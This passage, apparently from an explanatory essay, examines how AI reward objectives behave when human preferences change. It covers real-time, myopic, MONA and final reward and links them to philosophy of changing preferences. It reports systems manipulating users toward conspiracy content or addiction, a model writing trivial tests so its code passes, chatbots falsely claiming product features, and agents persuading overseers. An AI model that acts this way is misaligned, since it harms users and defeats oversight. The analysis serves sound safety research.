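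## Scoring each moment by the preferences held at that moment

Initial reward ignores the preferences a person comes to hold later, and re-planning takes them up only once they have arrived. Real-time reward counts them in advance, by scoring each step with the reward function the person has at that step:

U_RT(ξ) = R_{θ₀}(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_{θ₁}(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_{θ_{H−1}}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

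The formula differs from initial reward only in the subscript of R, which now changes as the person's preferences change. If Alice is health-conscious in March and relaxed about burgers in April, her health-conscious reward function scores March and her relaxed one scores April. Her March opinion about eating burgers in April does not count toward the total.

The intuition behind this objective, as Carroll and colleagues put it, is that only the current self experiences a moment, so only that self should judge it. If Alice enjoys her dinner in April, an assistant that marks it down for breaking a rule she no longer cares about seems officious. Real-time reward also avoids the worst results of initial reward. Initial reward gives no penalty for Derek's ten unhappy steps as a poet, but real-time reward scores them at −100, and the best policy is to leave him alone. The assistant also has no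 reason to frighten a man about dehydration if that lowers his reward from −1 a day to −5.

To maximise real-time reward, a system has to predict how the person's preferences will change, including any changes it causes. It therefore has an incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy, just as the diamond-collecting agent had an incentive to replace its utility function with an easier one. Alice's assistant can't rewrite her preferences directly, but soothing her worries about her health has a similar effect.

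### When changing someone pays off

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state. Showing him conspiracy content at the first step scores −100, which is 110 less than the 10 that doing nothing would have scored. At every later step he is in the influenced state and gives the content 100, which is 90 more than he would have given inaction in his natural state. It therefore takes two later steps to make up for the initial loss.

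| Horizon | Never showing the content | Always showing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With a horizon of three or more steps, the best policy turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one. Natural Bob would score three steps of this plan at −300, but only the first −100 counts, because the objective uses influenced Bob's preferences from the second step on. If Bob starts out influenced, the system keeps him that way at every horizon, since a step without content would score −100.

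The AI trainer's numbers are the same as Bob's, so real-time reward recommends constant nudging for the same reason that it recommends conspiracy content.

In the soup-making game Overcooked, each soup needs three onions and one plate, so a player who cares only about onions can collect three points of enjoyment per soup, compared with one for a player who cares only about plates. Carroll and colleagues point out that if the player starts out liking plates, the robot therefore has a reason to block the plates until he gives up and starts handling onions, which will lead him to like onions more.

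Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for problems with two preference states, an original state θ_A and a changed state θ_B. The problem must be finite, and every action must have a certain outcome. The person moves to θ_B only if the system takes a particular action in a world state that it can reach, and can never move back. To state the result, let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average real-time reward per step, over an unlimited run, when the system follows policy π from world state s and preference state θ:

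r̄(π, s, θ) = lim_{h→∞} (1/h) × U_RT(first h steps)

Let s_B be the world state immediately after the change, and let r̄*_A be the best average that the system can achieve without ever causing the change. The theorem states that if some policy π satisfies

r̄(π, s_B, θ_B) − r̄*_A > ε, for some ε > 0,

then real-time reward creates an incentive to influence once the horizon is long enough. In other words, if the person would on average score events higher after the change than they possibly could without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

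The proof compares a fixed loss with a growing gain. Causing the change takes a finite number of steps, so although the rewards during those steps may be very poor, the total loss is a fixed amount C. Because the problem is finite and deterministic, every fixed rule for acting ends up repeating a cycle of situations, so it has a definite average reward. After the change, the better cycle gains more than ε per step on average over any course that avoids the change. The advantage after h steps is therefore at least about εh − C, which is positive for any h well above C/ε.

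The theorem doesn't limit how bad C can be. A change that first lowered the total score by 1,000 and then added 0.5 per step would make up the loss after 2,000 steps, or forty days for an assistant that acts fifty times a day.

Bob's case illustrates this arithmetic but does not fall under the theorem, because one step without content returns him to his natural state. The theorem requires the change to be permanent and certain, which excludes most real changes of mind. This requirement simplifies the proof, but Bob and the Overcooked player show that the incentive can arise without it. The theorem covers good changes as well as bad ones. A tutor that maximised real-time reward might spend months on tedious exercises because the pupil would enjoy mathematics for decades afterwards.

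### Overruling preferences that agree

Bob's two preference states favor different actions, so no policy can satisfy both. Real-time reward can also favor a policy that conflicts with both preference states when they agree. Carroll and colleagues construct a case with two preference states and one action besides doing nothing. They give only the numbers, but we can imagine that the action is sending the person a flattering message. The person is cheerful at the next step if the system sends the message and subdued if it doesn't.

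| | No message | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Reward according to the subdued self | 5 | 0 |
| Reward according to the cheerful self | 25 | 20 |

Both selves prefer that the system never send a message, each by a margin of 5. The same policy is optimal for both, so the problem is not normatively ambiguous.

Real-time reward nevertheless favours sending messages until the last step. Suppose the person starts out subdued and the horizon is three steps. Never sending a message scores 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Sending two messages and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the cheerful self scores the second and third steps. The messages therefore raise real-time reward by 30, even though they lower the total by 10 under either self's reward function, from 15 to 5 for the subdued self and from 75 to 65 for the cheerful self.

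The gain comes entirely from the cheerful self scoring everything 20 points higher. If we subtracted 20 from both of that self's rewards, its preferences between policies would stay the same, but silence would now maximize real-time reward. Adding a constant to a single fixed reward function doesn't change the best policy over a fixed number of steps, but when a person has several reward functions and the system can choose which one will be in force, the constants can determine which policy is best.

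Carroll and colleagues reject the argument that the messages are justified because a cheerful person is better off, which someone who thinks of reward as a measure of happiness might make. In their view, the person's own reward functions should already reflect whether being cheered up is worth the flattery, and under both functions it is not. Although a reward function can't rate a change of mood directly, the subdued self could have scored the message highly for its effect, but scored it 0.

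### Whether the right numbers would justify the result

A defender of real-time reward can accept this arithmetic. If influenced Bob really gains 100 from each step of conspiracy content and natural Bob loses only 110 at the start, the defender can argue that the influence does more good than harm, and that we are uncomfortable with this conclusion because we don't believe the numbers.

The reply assumes that the value of a stretch of life is the sum of the values of its moments, which philosophers including Parfit have disputed. It also assumes that the two Bobs' scores share a common scale, an assumption that is also a problem for averages. And the designer must have learned both reward functions accurately enough to trust the comparison.

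Carroll and colleagues test the reply by asking what the right numbers would be. If natural Bob thinks becoming a conspiracy theorist is very bad, perhaps his score for the first exposure should be much lower than −100, and lower still when the horizon is longer. Suppose natural Bob scores that exposure −x and influenced Bob scores each later one y. Over ten steps, constant content then scores 9y − x, while inaction scores 100. If y is 100, natural Bob can prevent the influence by setting x to 801. Influenced Bob can restore it by raising y to 101. Natural Bob then needs an x above 809, and neither ever has a reason to stop. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting, and doubt that designers could easily prevent it.

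Natural Bob may be sincere when he gives the larger number, so a defender can't explain the problem as dishonesty alone. The defender could fairly say that any method that adds up people's scores rewards exaggeration, and that this doesn't prove honest scores are meaningless. But Bob scores only one step, the last before he changes, and he mostly objects to what comes after it. If someone asks him to rate the first exposure together with everything it will lead to, his honest answer will depend on how long he expects to remain a conspiracy theorist. If they ask about the exposure alone, he may well say −100, and that score will leave out his objection to the years that follow. Since both answers are sincere, the defender needs to explain which question a designer should ask, and real-time reward doesn't specify one.

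### Planning less far ahead

If influence pays only over long horizons, an obvious remedy is to shorten them. The extreme version is myopic reward, which is re-planning with a horizon of one. At each step, the system chooses the action with the highest value of

E [ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

Like re-planning over longer horizons, this leaves natural Bob alone and keeps influenced Bob influenced.

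Researchers have disagreed about whether shorter horizons reduce the incentive to influence people. Carroll and colleagues reconcile their positions by distinguishing three effects of the horizon.

The horizon limits which kinds of influence a system can learn. If changing someone's mind takes twenty steps, a system that plans over only ten during training can't learn to do it. The limit applies to teaching a difficult concept as much as to manipulation.

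The horizon also determines whether influencing Bob increases the total score. With a horizon of two, the system can influence him, but doing so doesn't increase the total because there isn't enough time to recover the first step's loss.

The third effect works in the other direction, since a short horizon can hide the damage that influence does later. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets a click today but leaves the reader disillusioned with the site. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that a trusting reader rates ordinary news 5 and clickbait 7, while a disillusioned reader rates them 1 and 0. Clickbait makes the reader disillusioned at the next step, and a step of ordinary news restores their trust.

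A myopic system shows the trusting reader clickbait, which scores 7, then news, which scores 1 while the reader recovers, and then repeats the cycle. Over four steps it scores 7 + 1 + 7 + 1 = 16, whereas showing news throughout would have scored 20. A system that looks two steps ahead and re-plans each time would show the news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Even a long-horizon system may show clickbait at the end of a fixed-length run, because the reader's disillusionment then falls outside the total.

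Since these effects can combine, influence that becomes worthwhile at a longer horizon may stop being worthwhile at an even longer one. In one of Carroll and colleagues' worked examples, inaction gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, then one less at every step after that, like a fad that wears off.

| Horizon | Inaction | Influence |
|---|---|---|
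| 2 | 2 | −20 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

The incentive exists only for horizons from 6 to 15. Carroll and colleagues also construct an artificial case in which influence is optimal at every odd horizon and suboptimal at every even one. They think influence in real cases will seldom switch between optimal and suboptimal more than once or twice, but a real system has many kinds of influence available, each with its own thresholds. A developer who lengthens the horizon to eliminate clickbait may give the system an incentive to cultivate addiction, which takes longer to produce and longer to increase the system's reward.

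Some recent criticism of chatbots concerns this third effect. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that training on what users prefer in the moment favours instant gratification, because people often prefer it. Training labels usually record which of two responses someone preferred within a single session. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models to be optimised for well-being, argues that such labels reinforce agreement and validation even where these work against the user's longer-term interests.

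*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for this tendency in a preference model, which is a model trained to predict which responses people will favour. It used 360 synthetic prompts that invited responses likely to weaken a user's own judgement. For example, a user might ask the AI system to settle a question of values, and the system could either give a verdict or direct the user back to what they cared about. The preference model sometimes favoured the disempowering response over an alternative. The paper suggests a possible reason, which is that people favour such responses in the short term. Because the prompts were unrepresentative of ordinary use, the result indicates that the error can occur but not how common it is.

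*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes measuring how users change over long periods and using the results in training, as rewards or constraints. This would reveal harms that single-session labels miss. It would also lengthen the effective horizon, and under real-time reward, a longer horizon lets a system gain more reward by influencing users slowly. The paper calls for training to penalise the degradation of preferences. This would counteract the incentive to cause any change the designers classify as degradation, but they would have to decide in advance which changes those are.

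### Far-sighted behaviour from one-step choices

Setting a system's planning horizon to one step is not always enough to keep it myopic. Many recommender systems choose each item separately, without planning ahead, but they choose the item with the highest predicted value on a long-term measure, such as how long the user will stay in the session. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining such a system can make it behave as if it planned over the whole session.

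This can happen with Bob's numbers. Suppose each session lasts three steps and Bob starts it in his natural state. For each possible action, the system predicts his total real-time reward over the rest of the session. It first acts at random and fits its predictions to the results. It then chooses the action with the higher predicted total, except for just enough random choices to keep learning about both actions, and fits its predictions again to the new data.

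| Source of the data | Predicted total if the first action is nothing | Predicted total if the first action is content |
|---|---|---|
| Random choices | −57.5 | −122.5 |
| Choices based on the first predictions | 30 | 100 |

When the system chooses at random, influencing Bob early scores worse on average than leaving him alone, because half the time the system fails to show influenced Bob the content he wants. After the first round of training, the system therefore leaves natural Bob alone, but it has also learned to show content to influenced Bob. As a result, sessions in the next round of data that happen to begin with content score 100 at each remaining step. In the system's second set of predictions, showing natural Bob the content has the higher score, so the system does so from then on.

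The system makes each choice by comparing two predictions about a single action, without planning. The predictions depend on what the system will do afterwards, and retraining keeps them up to date. In reinforcement learning terms, fitting the predictions evaluates the current policy, and choosing the action with the highest prediction improves it. Repeating these two steps leads to the best long-term policy if the predictions are accurate enough. The system's horizon is effectively the longest one contained in the measure it predicts.

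Carroll and colleagues note that accurate long-term predictions are hard to obtain, that users and content change between rounds of training, and that real platforms also filter and reorder recommendations to make them more varied. How much these factors weaken the effect is an open question.

Retraining on a long-term measure is at least easy to spot, because the measure refers to the future. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that far-sighted behaviour can emerge even when the measure covers only the present step. They studied systems that can improve their performance by changing the people or data they encounter. They call an incentive to do this "hidden" if the system behaves as though the incentive were absent, and they asked whether a change in the training method could reveal it.

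In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected at the previous step | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated at the previous step | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always earns ½ more at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that maximises only its current reward should therefore defect every time and earn −½ a step, although constant cooperation would earn 0. Krueger and colleagues trained agents to maximise only the current reward and treated frequent cooperation as a failure, because it meant the agent was giving up current reward to increase its future reward.

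Agents trained by the ordinary method passed the test. The researchers then added population-based training, a common technique that trains many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. The reward was unchanged, but agents in large populations often failed the test by cooperating. Selection favours learners whose earlier actions have left them in a good position, even though no individual learner is trained to seek one. Failures were more frequent in larger populations and with more frequent replacement.

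The effect appeared even when the replacements happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner cooperating now was probably also cooperating a step ago, so cooperation is correlated with higher current reward. They found a similar confusion in Q-learning agents without population-based training. In 10 of 30 runs, these agents settled into cooperating most of the time, but this required a specially chosen starting point, without which they always learned to defect.

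Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender learned to predict which article a user would click on, and it chose one article to put at the top of the page. Seeing a topic there increased that type of user's interest in it. Users became more likely to return if they liked the top article and less likely if they disliked it. The recommender could therefore make its predictions more accurate either by learning about its users or by changing their interests and driving away those whose clicks were hard to predict.

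The experiment consisted of 20 trials with populations of 20 learners, with and without population-based training. Population-based training made accuracy rise faster, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users shift faster, and interests changed more overall. When compared at the same level of accuracy, it caused more change above 60 per cent accuracy and less below, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders benefited from the incentive.

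This simulation is weaker evidence about real readers than about training methods. Krueger and colleagues built the influence into the environment, and their results held only when the mix of users changed faster than individual interests did. Some of the measured shift came from users leaving rather than from changes in anyone's preferences. But the comparison between the two training methods doesn't depend on how realistic the simulated readers are. Both versions used the same measure of success, and the one with the extra selection step changed its users more.

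The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner gets the later benefit of its actions. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent in some small populations. In the news simulation, it made no significant difference to how much users changed.

Even when hiding the incentive works, it doesn't give the system a reason to preserve people's preferences. Krueger and colleagues consider this an advantage, because they don't want a system to stop people from changing their minds in response to good arguments. Their reasoning is limited, because a system can lock people in without any motive to do so, as the myopic system does when it keeps Bob influenced.

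### Foresight supplied by an overseer

Myopic training gives up long-term planning along with long-term influence. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way of recovering some of the planning. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system still looks only one step ahead, but its reward for an action has two parts:

r_MONA(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

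The first part, r_I, is the immediate reward. The second, r_A, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must base this estimate on their own judgement, without observing what the action led to. This rule matters because, by the retraining argument, a measure that records later outcomes brings back the long horizon. Farquhar and colleagues likewise found that when approval depended on outcomes, their agents could again learn harmful multi-step plans.

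They also proved that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has an instrumental control incentive over every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has one only over the current state and the two parts of its current reward. The proof uses the causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues applied to reward tampering.

One of their experiments resembles preference change in its structure. A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the researchers scored partly by whether it passed those tests. The model could therefore influence the standard it was judged by. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write valid but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better code. No person's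 preferences changed in this experiment, so it supports using MONA for preference change only by analogy.

The method handles the clickbait example well if the overseer understands readers. Such an overseer can predict that lost trust from a misleading headline will lower the next step's score by 4. This reduces the headline's score from 7 to 3, so the system serves the news, which scores 5. For Bob, the result depends on how the overseer evaluates his future. Suppose that two steps remain after the current one. An overseer who scores those steps by the preferences Bob will hold at the time will forecast 200 if the system influences him now and 20 if it doesn't, so they will give influence an approval of 180. The influencing content then scores −100 + 180 = 80, compared with 10 for doing nothing, and the one-step system influences Bob just as a far-sighted one would. An overseer who judges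 the future by natural Bob's preferences would reject the influence. MONA restricts the system to plans that the overseer can foresee and endorse, but somebody still has to choose which preferences the overseer uses to judge them.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't prevent undesirable behaviour that is rewarded within a single step, such as sycophancy, in which a chatbot tells users what they want to hear. They also expected agents to be less capable, because agents would not learn good strategies that overseers fail to understand. In 2025, they did not recommend the method for existing systems. A MONA agent also still has an incentive to convince the overseer that an action will turn out well. If the overseer is the user, the agent has an incentive to change the mind of the person it is supposed to serve, and the reward for doing so comes within one step.

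## Acting on the preferences a person will have later

Real-time reward collects a score at every step. Final reward waits until the last step, then applies the preferences the person holds at that point to everything that has happened:

U_FR(ξ) = R_{θ_H}(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_{θ_H}(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + R_{θ_H}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

Here θ_H is the preference state in which the last action leaves the person. The formula is the one for initial reward with θ_H in place of θ₀. (A different way of serving later preferences uses those the person would have had without the system.)

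The case for final reward is that people often judge a decision better once they have lived with it. A nurse ten years into her career knows which parts of her training were worth the misery, and her opinion now seems a better guide than what she thought at eighteen or in the middle of a night shift. Carroll and colleagues motivate the objective in this way, arguing that people's wants and evaluations generally become more refined over time. But they think this reasoning has a serious gap, because it leaves out the system's own effect on those evaluations.

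### Choosing who does the scoring

Bob's numbers show the gap. He starts in his natural state, and the system has three steps.

| What the system does | Bob at the end | Final reward | Real-time reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing, nothing, nothing | natural | 30 | 30 |
| content, content, content | influenced | 300 | 100 |
| nothing, nothing, content | influenced | −100 | −80 |
| content, content, nothing | natural | −190 | −100 |

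Both objectives favour constant conspiracy content, final reward by 270 points and real-time reward by 70. The 200-point difference comes from the first exposure, which natural Bob scores −100 at the time. Final reward replaces that score with influenced Bob's 100.

With a horizon of one, the best policy under real-time reward is not to influence Bob. Shortening the horizon does not protect him under final reward, because the system's only action also determines which version of Bob scores it. Showing the content scores 100, and doing nothing scores 10. Natural Bob could prevent the influence under real-time reward by giving the first exposure a low enough score. Under final reward, even a score of minus a million would leave the best policy unchanged, because a successful influence attempt removes his reward function from the calculation. Carroll and colleagues describe final reward as even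 more of a "carte blanche" for influence than real-time reward.

When the outcome of every action is certain, the system can find the best policy in two steps. For each set of preferences the person could end up with, it finds the course of events leading to those preferences that the person would then rate highest. It then picks the course with the highest rating overall.

This search rewards influence just before the end. In the earlier example of the flattering message that neither self wants, real-time reward favours flattery until the last step. Final reward favours silence for two steps and one message at the third, which leaves the person cheerful when the run is scored. The cheerful self rates this run at 25 + 25 + 20 = 70, whereas the subdued self would rate silence throughout at 15.

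The clickbait example has a similar result. Four steps of ordinary news score 20. Three steps of clickbait followed by one of news, which restores the reader's trust, score 7 + 7 + 7 + 5 = 26, because the reader's trusting preferences at the end determine the score for every step. The reader's disillusionment during three of the four steps doesn't affect the total. A real reader would probably remember the disappointment and rate the headlines lower. Final reward can improve on the judgements people make at the time only if the final preferences include that kind of hindsight.

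### Learning how things turned out

A person's verdict can change over time because they learn something new or because their preferences change. Suppose Alice buys a television because a shopping assistant tells her it has 8K resolution, which she wants. She is pleased until it arrives and turns out to have 4K. Her verdict changes because she has better information, but she still wants the same things from a television. Now suppose the assistant persuades her that resolution doesn't matter. She is pleased with the 4K set when it arrives, and stays pleased, because her preference has changed. Final reward treats the two cases alike, since a preference state includes beliefs as well as tastes.

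*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies the first kind of change. It addresses a fault in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give the responses people prefer in comparisons. An evaluator who rates advice straight after a conversation has to guess its results. The conversation itself can distort that guess, and training then favours advice that raises hopes.

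Their analysis gives the user a fixed preference parameter θ and defines the value of what follows a conversation ending at time k as

U = γᵏ r(s_k, a_k; θ) + … + γᵏ⁺ᴺ r(s_{k+N}, a_{k+N}; θ)

where r is the reward at each later step, γ is a discount factor below 1, and the actions are the user's own. The *foresight value* is the average of U over the situations the user believes possible after talking to the assistant. The *hindsight value* is the average over situations drawn from a separate model of the world, which the designers can keep from seeing the conversation. An assistant can raise the foresight value by misleading the user about the world. It can't raise the hindsight value that way, even if the world model is inaccurate, because the model's errors don't depend on what the assistant said.

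In the main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see each product's price and eight features, while the customer had to ask. After the customer bought something or declined to, a larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, compared pairs of conversations as the evaluator. For the baseline, it judged the conversations alone. For the hindsight method, it first received a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. Training used 10,000 comparisons per task. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product failed the requirement, and otherwise the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid.

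After training on immediate feedback with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the small model Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the small model itself simulated the outcomes. In one example, where no product had 8K resolution, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that two did, while the hindsight-trained chatbot said that none did.

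Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement, and buyers could then return it.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
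| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots at first, so their first ratings gave almost no sign of which one had served them better. The hindsight training also carried over somewhat to other tasks. On a benchmark that tests for fabricated claims, the untrained model averaged 0.44, the baseline 0.43 and the hindsight-trained model 0.50.

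These are good results for problems of information, in a setting where one check settles whether the advice was sound. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer and more complex chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulation. But the experiments don't test changed preferences. They assigned each participant a requirement and computed true utility from it, so a buyer whom the chatbot had talked out of wanting 8K would still have counted as a failure. In training, however, the reward comes from the evaluator's comparison, and the evaluator has also seen the conversation. An evaluator persuaded that resolution doesn't matter could learn the true outcome and still approve, so simulated hindsight removes the gain from misrepresenting the television but not the gain from changing what someone wants from it.

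Whether a system can change a person's preferences also affects how long a designer should wait before asking for that person's verdict. Liang and colleagues prove that an N-step lookahead estimates the difference in value between two policies with an error of at most γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards. The error shrinks towards zero as N grows, so a later verdict is more accurate if preferences are fixed. If the system can change them, a longer wait also gives it more time to do so.

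### Better off, as judged by themselves

Lawyers and economists have debated a similar standard for nudges, which are reminders, warnings, default settings and other ways of steering people that leave all their options open. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017) defends this standard in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* on the grounds that people's welfare is what matters and their own judgements are a good, though imperfect, test of it. This raises the question of whether to use the judgement people make before the nudge or the one they make after it.

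Serving a person's later preferences often gives the same result as serving their earlier ones. Luke has heart disease and forgets his medication, so his doctor texts him reminders. He already wanted to take the pills, and he is glad of the reminders afterwards. But the two can conflict. Jonathan likes talking on the phone while driving until a set of vivid warnings puts him off, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings went against his earlier preferences but fit his later ones. Mary has no earlier preference. She comes to prefer whichever plan her health insurer enrols her in, whether it is cheap and basic or expensive and comprehensive. Either default would satisfy her later preferences, although the insurer can choose only one.

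Sunstein was answering the economist Robert Sugden, who had criticised the standard. In a reply that Collins quotes in *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Sugden discusses Thomas, another of Sunstein's examples, who will be happy with or without an operation depending on what his doctor advises. Sugden argues that, on Sunstein's reading, any nudge that changes Thomas's decision makes him better off as judged by himself. He also doubts that nudges of this kind work by changing preferences.

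Sunstein accepts that the test may not select a single option, but says it still rules some out. If an employer puts salad at the front of the cafeteria and a worker takes it but dislikes it, the nudge has failed. To choose between Mary's two plans, he would examine her welfare directly or look at what well-informed people choose when they have to decide actively. He is also somewhat uncomfortable with a test that a nudge can pass by altering preferences, and recalls the end of *1984*, where Winston Smith loves Big Brother.

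How much protection the test still offers depends on how much power the nudger has. A cafeteria manager can move the salad, but some workers will still dislike it. An AI system that talks to someone every day for a year might get them to like the salad, and then the test would rule out very little.

Final reward is more demanding than Sunstein's test because the system must find the outcome with the highest later score. If Mary would rate the basic plan 8 after defaulting into it and the comprehensive plan 9 after defaulting into that one, final reward selects the comprehensive plan. This compares the scores of two different later Marys, which requires a common scale. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, find the same indeterminacy in life-changing decisions, where people might be happy whichever way they chose. They think a direct measure of welfare may resolve it, despite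 serious questions about whether such different lives are comparable.

### Judging each life by the person who leads it

In *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), the philosopher Krister Bykvist defends such comparisons. He considers someone who knows that if they marry they will prefer being single, and that if they stay single they will prefer being married. Because their preference depends on which life they choose, he proposes asking how they would feel about each life while leading it.

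Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, argues for a similar view by deriving a contradiction from two principles that sound harmless:

1. A life is good for someone exactly when they would favour it while leading it.
2. If someone would prefer life A to life B whichever of the two they were leading, life A is better for them.

Suppose a person has the following attitudes towards different lives. A positive number means that they favour a life, a negative number means that they disfavour it, and 0 means that they are neutral.

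| | Attitude to life A | Attitude to life B |
|---|---|---|
| While leading life A | 0 | −2 |
| While leading life B | 8 | 6 |

The first principle implies that life B is good for this person and life A isn't, because they are neutral about life A while leading it. Life A therefore can't be better for them than life B. But the second principle implies that life A is better, because the person prefers it in both rows.

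Bykvist gives up the second principle. He imagines someone who would detest both lives equally (−20 each) while leading A and love both equally (20 each) while leading B. This person never prefers one life to the other, so a theory based only on preferences between lives implies that they are equally good, even though the person would hate leading A and love leading B. He concludes that we should compare the diagonal entries, which are 0 and 6 in the first table, and choose life B.

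Bykvist thinks that, for some attitudes, the conflict would disappear if the person knew in advance how they would come to feel. Many people would lose interest in marrying if they knew they would not want to be married. But personal ideals would survive this knowledge. Someone who wants to be honest wants it even for a future in which they have become dishonest and don't mind. Natural Bob's objection to conspiracy content looks like an ideal of this kind. Even so, Bykvist holds that an attitude someone would have only in a different life is irrelevant to how good their actual life is for them. If they love the life they lead and regret nothing, he sees no reason to consider it worse for them because they would have hated it had they lived differently.

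For Bob over three steps, the diagonal gives 30 for being left alone and 300 for constant content, the same as final reward. The diagonal also favours flattery over three steps, because the cheerful self rates constant flattery at 60 and the subdued self rates silence at only 15. Carroll and colleagues reject the flattering message because both selves prefer silence. The conclusions differ partly because the numbers are interpreted differently. Bykvist takes them to measure how strongly someone favours the life they are leading, so 60 is better than 15 even across different selves. Carroll and colleagues use them to rank what a system might do, so only the comparisons within each row matter.

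Bykvist's assumptions limit how far his argument supports final reward. He supposes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, which sets aside the conflict between earlier and later preferences in Bob's and Alice's cases. He also allows the theory to count only preferences that are rational, autonomous and authentic, and Bob's preferences may not meet that condition after he has been influenced. Finally, in the 2007 paper he asks which life is better for a person. Even if a convert's life were better for Bob, it wouldn't follow that somebody else may convert him without asking.

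### Decisions that change the standard

In her essay *Big Decisions* (2006), the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit tells of a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had become boring after having them. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. The decision was a mistake by his earlier standards but a success by his later ones. Ullmann-Margalit argued that ordinary theories of rational choice can't settle the matter, because they assume that a person's basic preferences stay the same after the decision.

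L. A. Paul added a second difficulty, which concerns what she calls transformative experiences, those that change both what people know and who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of falling in love for the first time. Paul's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To choose rationally in the usual sense, a person assigns a value to what each option would be like for them and picks the option with the best prospects.
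2. Before a transformative experience, they can't know what it will be like.
3. The experience may also change the preferences by which they would assign the value.
4. So they can't make the choice in the usual way, by imagining the outcome and consulting what they now want.

Someone considering such a change can ask people who have already gone through it. In *Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a single chance to become a vampire, when all your friends and relatives have already done so and tell you it is the best thing that has ever happened to them. Their reports may be sincere and accurate, but they reflect vampires' preferences, and someone still human may doubt that those preferences should settle what a human does.

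A system that could predict people's reactions perfectly would not face the difficulty in the second premise, though the person still would. The system would know that Bob will enjoy his new interests, or that the reluctant father will be happy. The third premise would still hold, and final reward handles it by treating the vampires' evaluation as decisive whenever it is higher.

Paul gives a different answer in a passage of her book that Rushton quotes in *Reading L.A. Paul's Transformative Experience*. She writes that living authentically partly involves discovering how one's own acts change one's preferences, even when the results are painful. On this view, a person may reasonably choose parenthood to find out who they will become. That reason depends on the person making the choice, so it doesn't support a system quietly changing someone because it predicts they will approve.

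### Contentment with what is available

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) addresses the worry that people may come to approve of too little. Its model is the fox in Aesop's fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called such preferences adaptive, and used them to criticise the idea that a social arrangement is good to the extent that it satisfies people's wants. If the arrangement has itself shaped those wants by limiting what people can hope for, satisfying them is poor evidence that the arrangement is good or that it does people no harm.

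Elster objected to only some preferences that fit a person's circumstances. Wanting grapes he can't have is uncomfortable, so the fox, who has never tasted them, stops wanting them without noticing the change. Elster contrasted him with people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as Stoics do, and with people who change their minds after trying both options. Someone who prefers the country after living in both the city and the country, for example, has learned something from experience.

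In *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), Donald Bruckner argued that philosophers had dismissed too many adaptive preferences as irrational. People constantly adjust their aims to what is possible, and a runner who gives up hope of the Olympics and comes to love coaching doesn't seem to be deceiving herself. Bruckner distinguished preferences worth pursuing from ones like the fox's by whether the person endorses them on reflection. If the runner endorses her love of coaching in this way, it can be worth pursuing even though it began in disappointment.

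Bruckner's test is plausible for preferences that people form by adjusting to ordinary limits. It is less plausible when an AI system is rewarded according to the person's later judgement, because the system can influence both the preference and the person's appraisal of it. Elster's problem also becomes worse under final reward. In the fable, nobody gains from the fox's change of mind, but a system that maximised final reward would have an incentive to change the fox's mind whenever that was easier than fetching the grapes.

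### A recovered addict and a contented student

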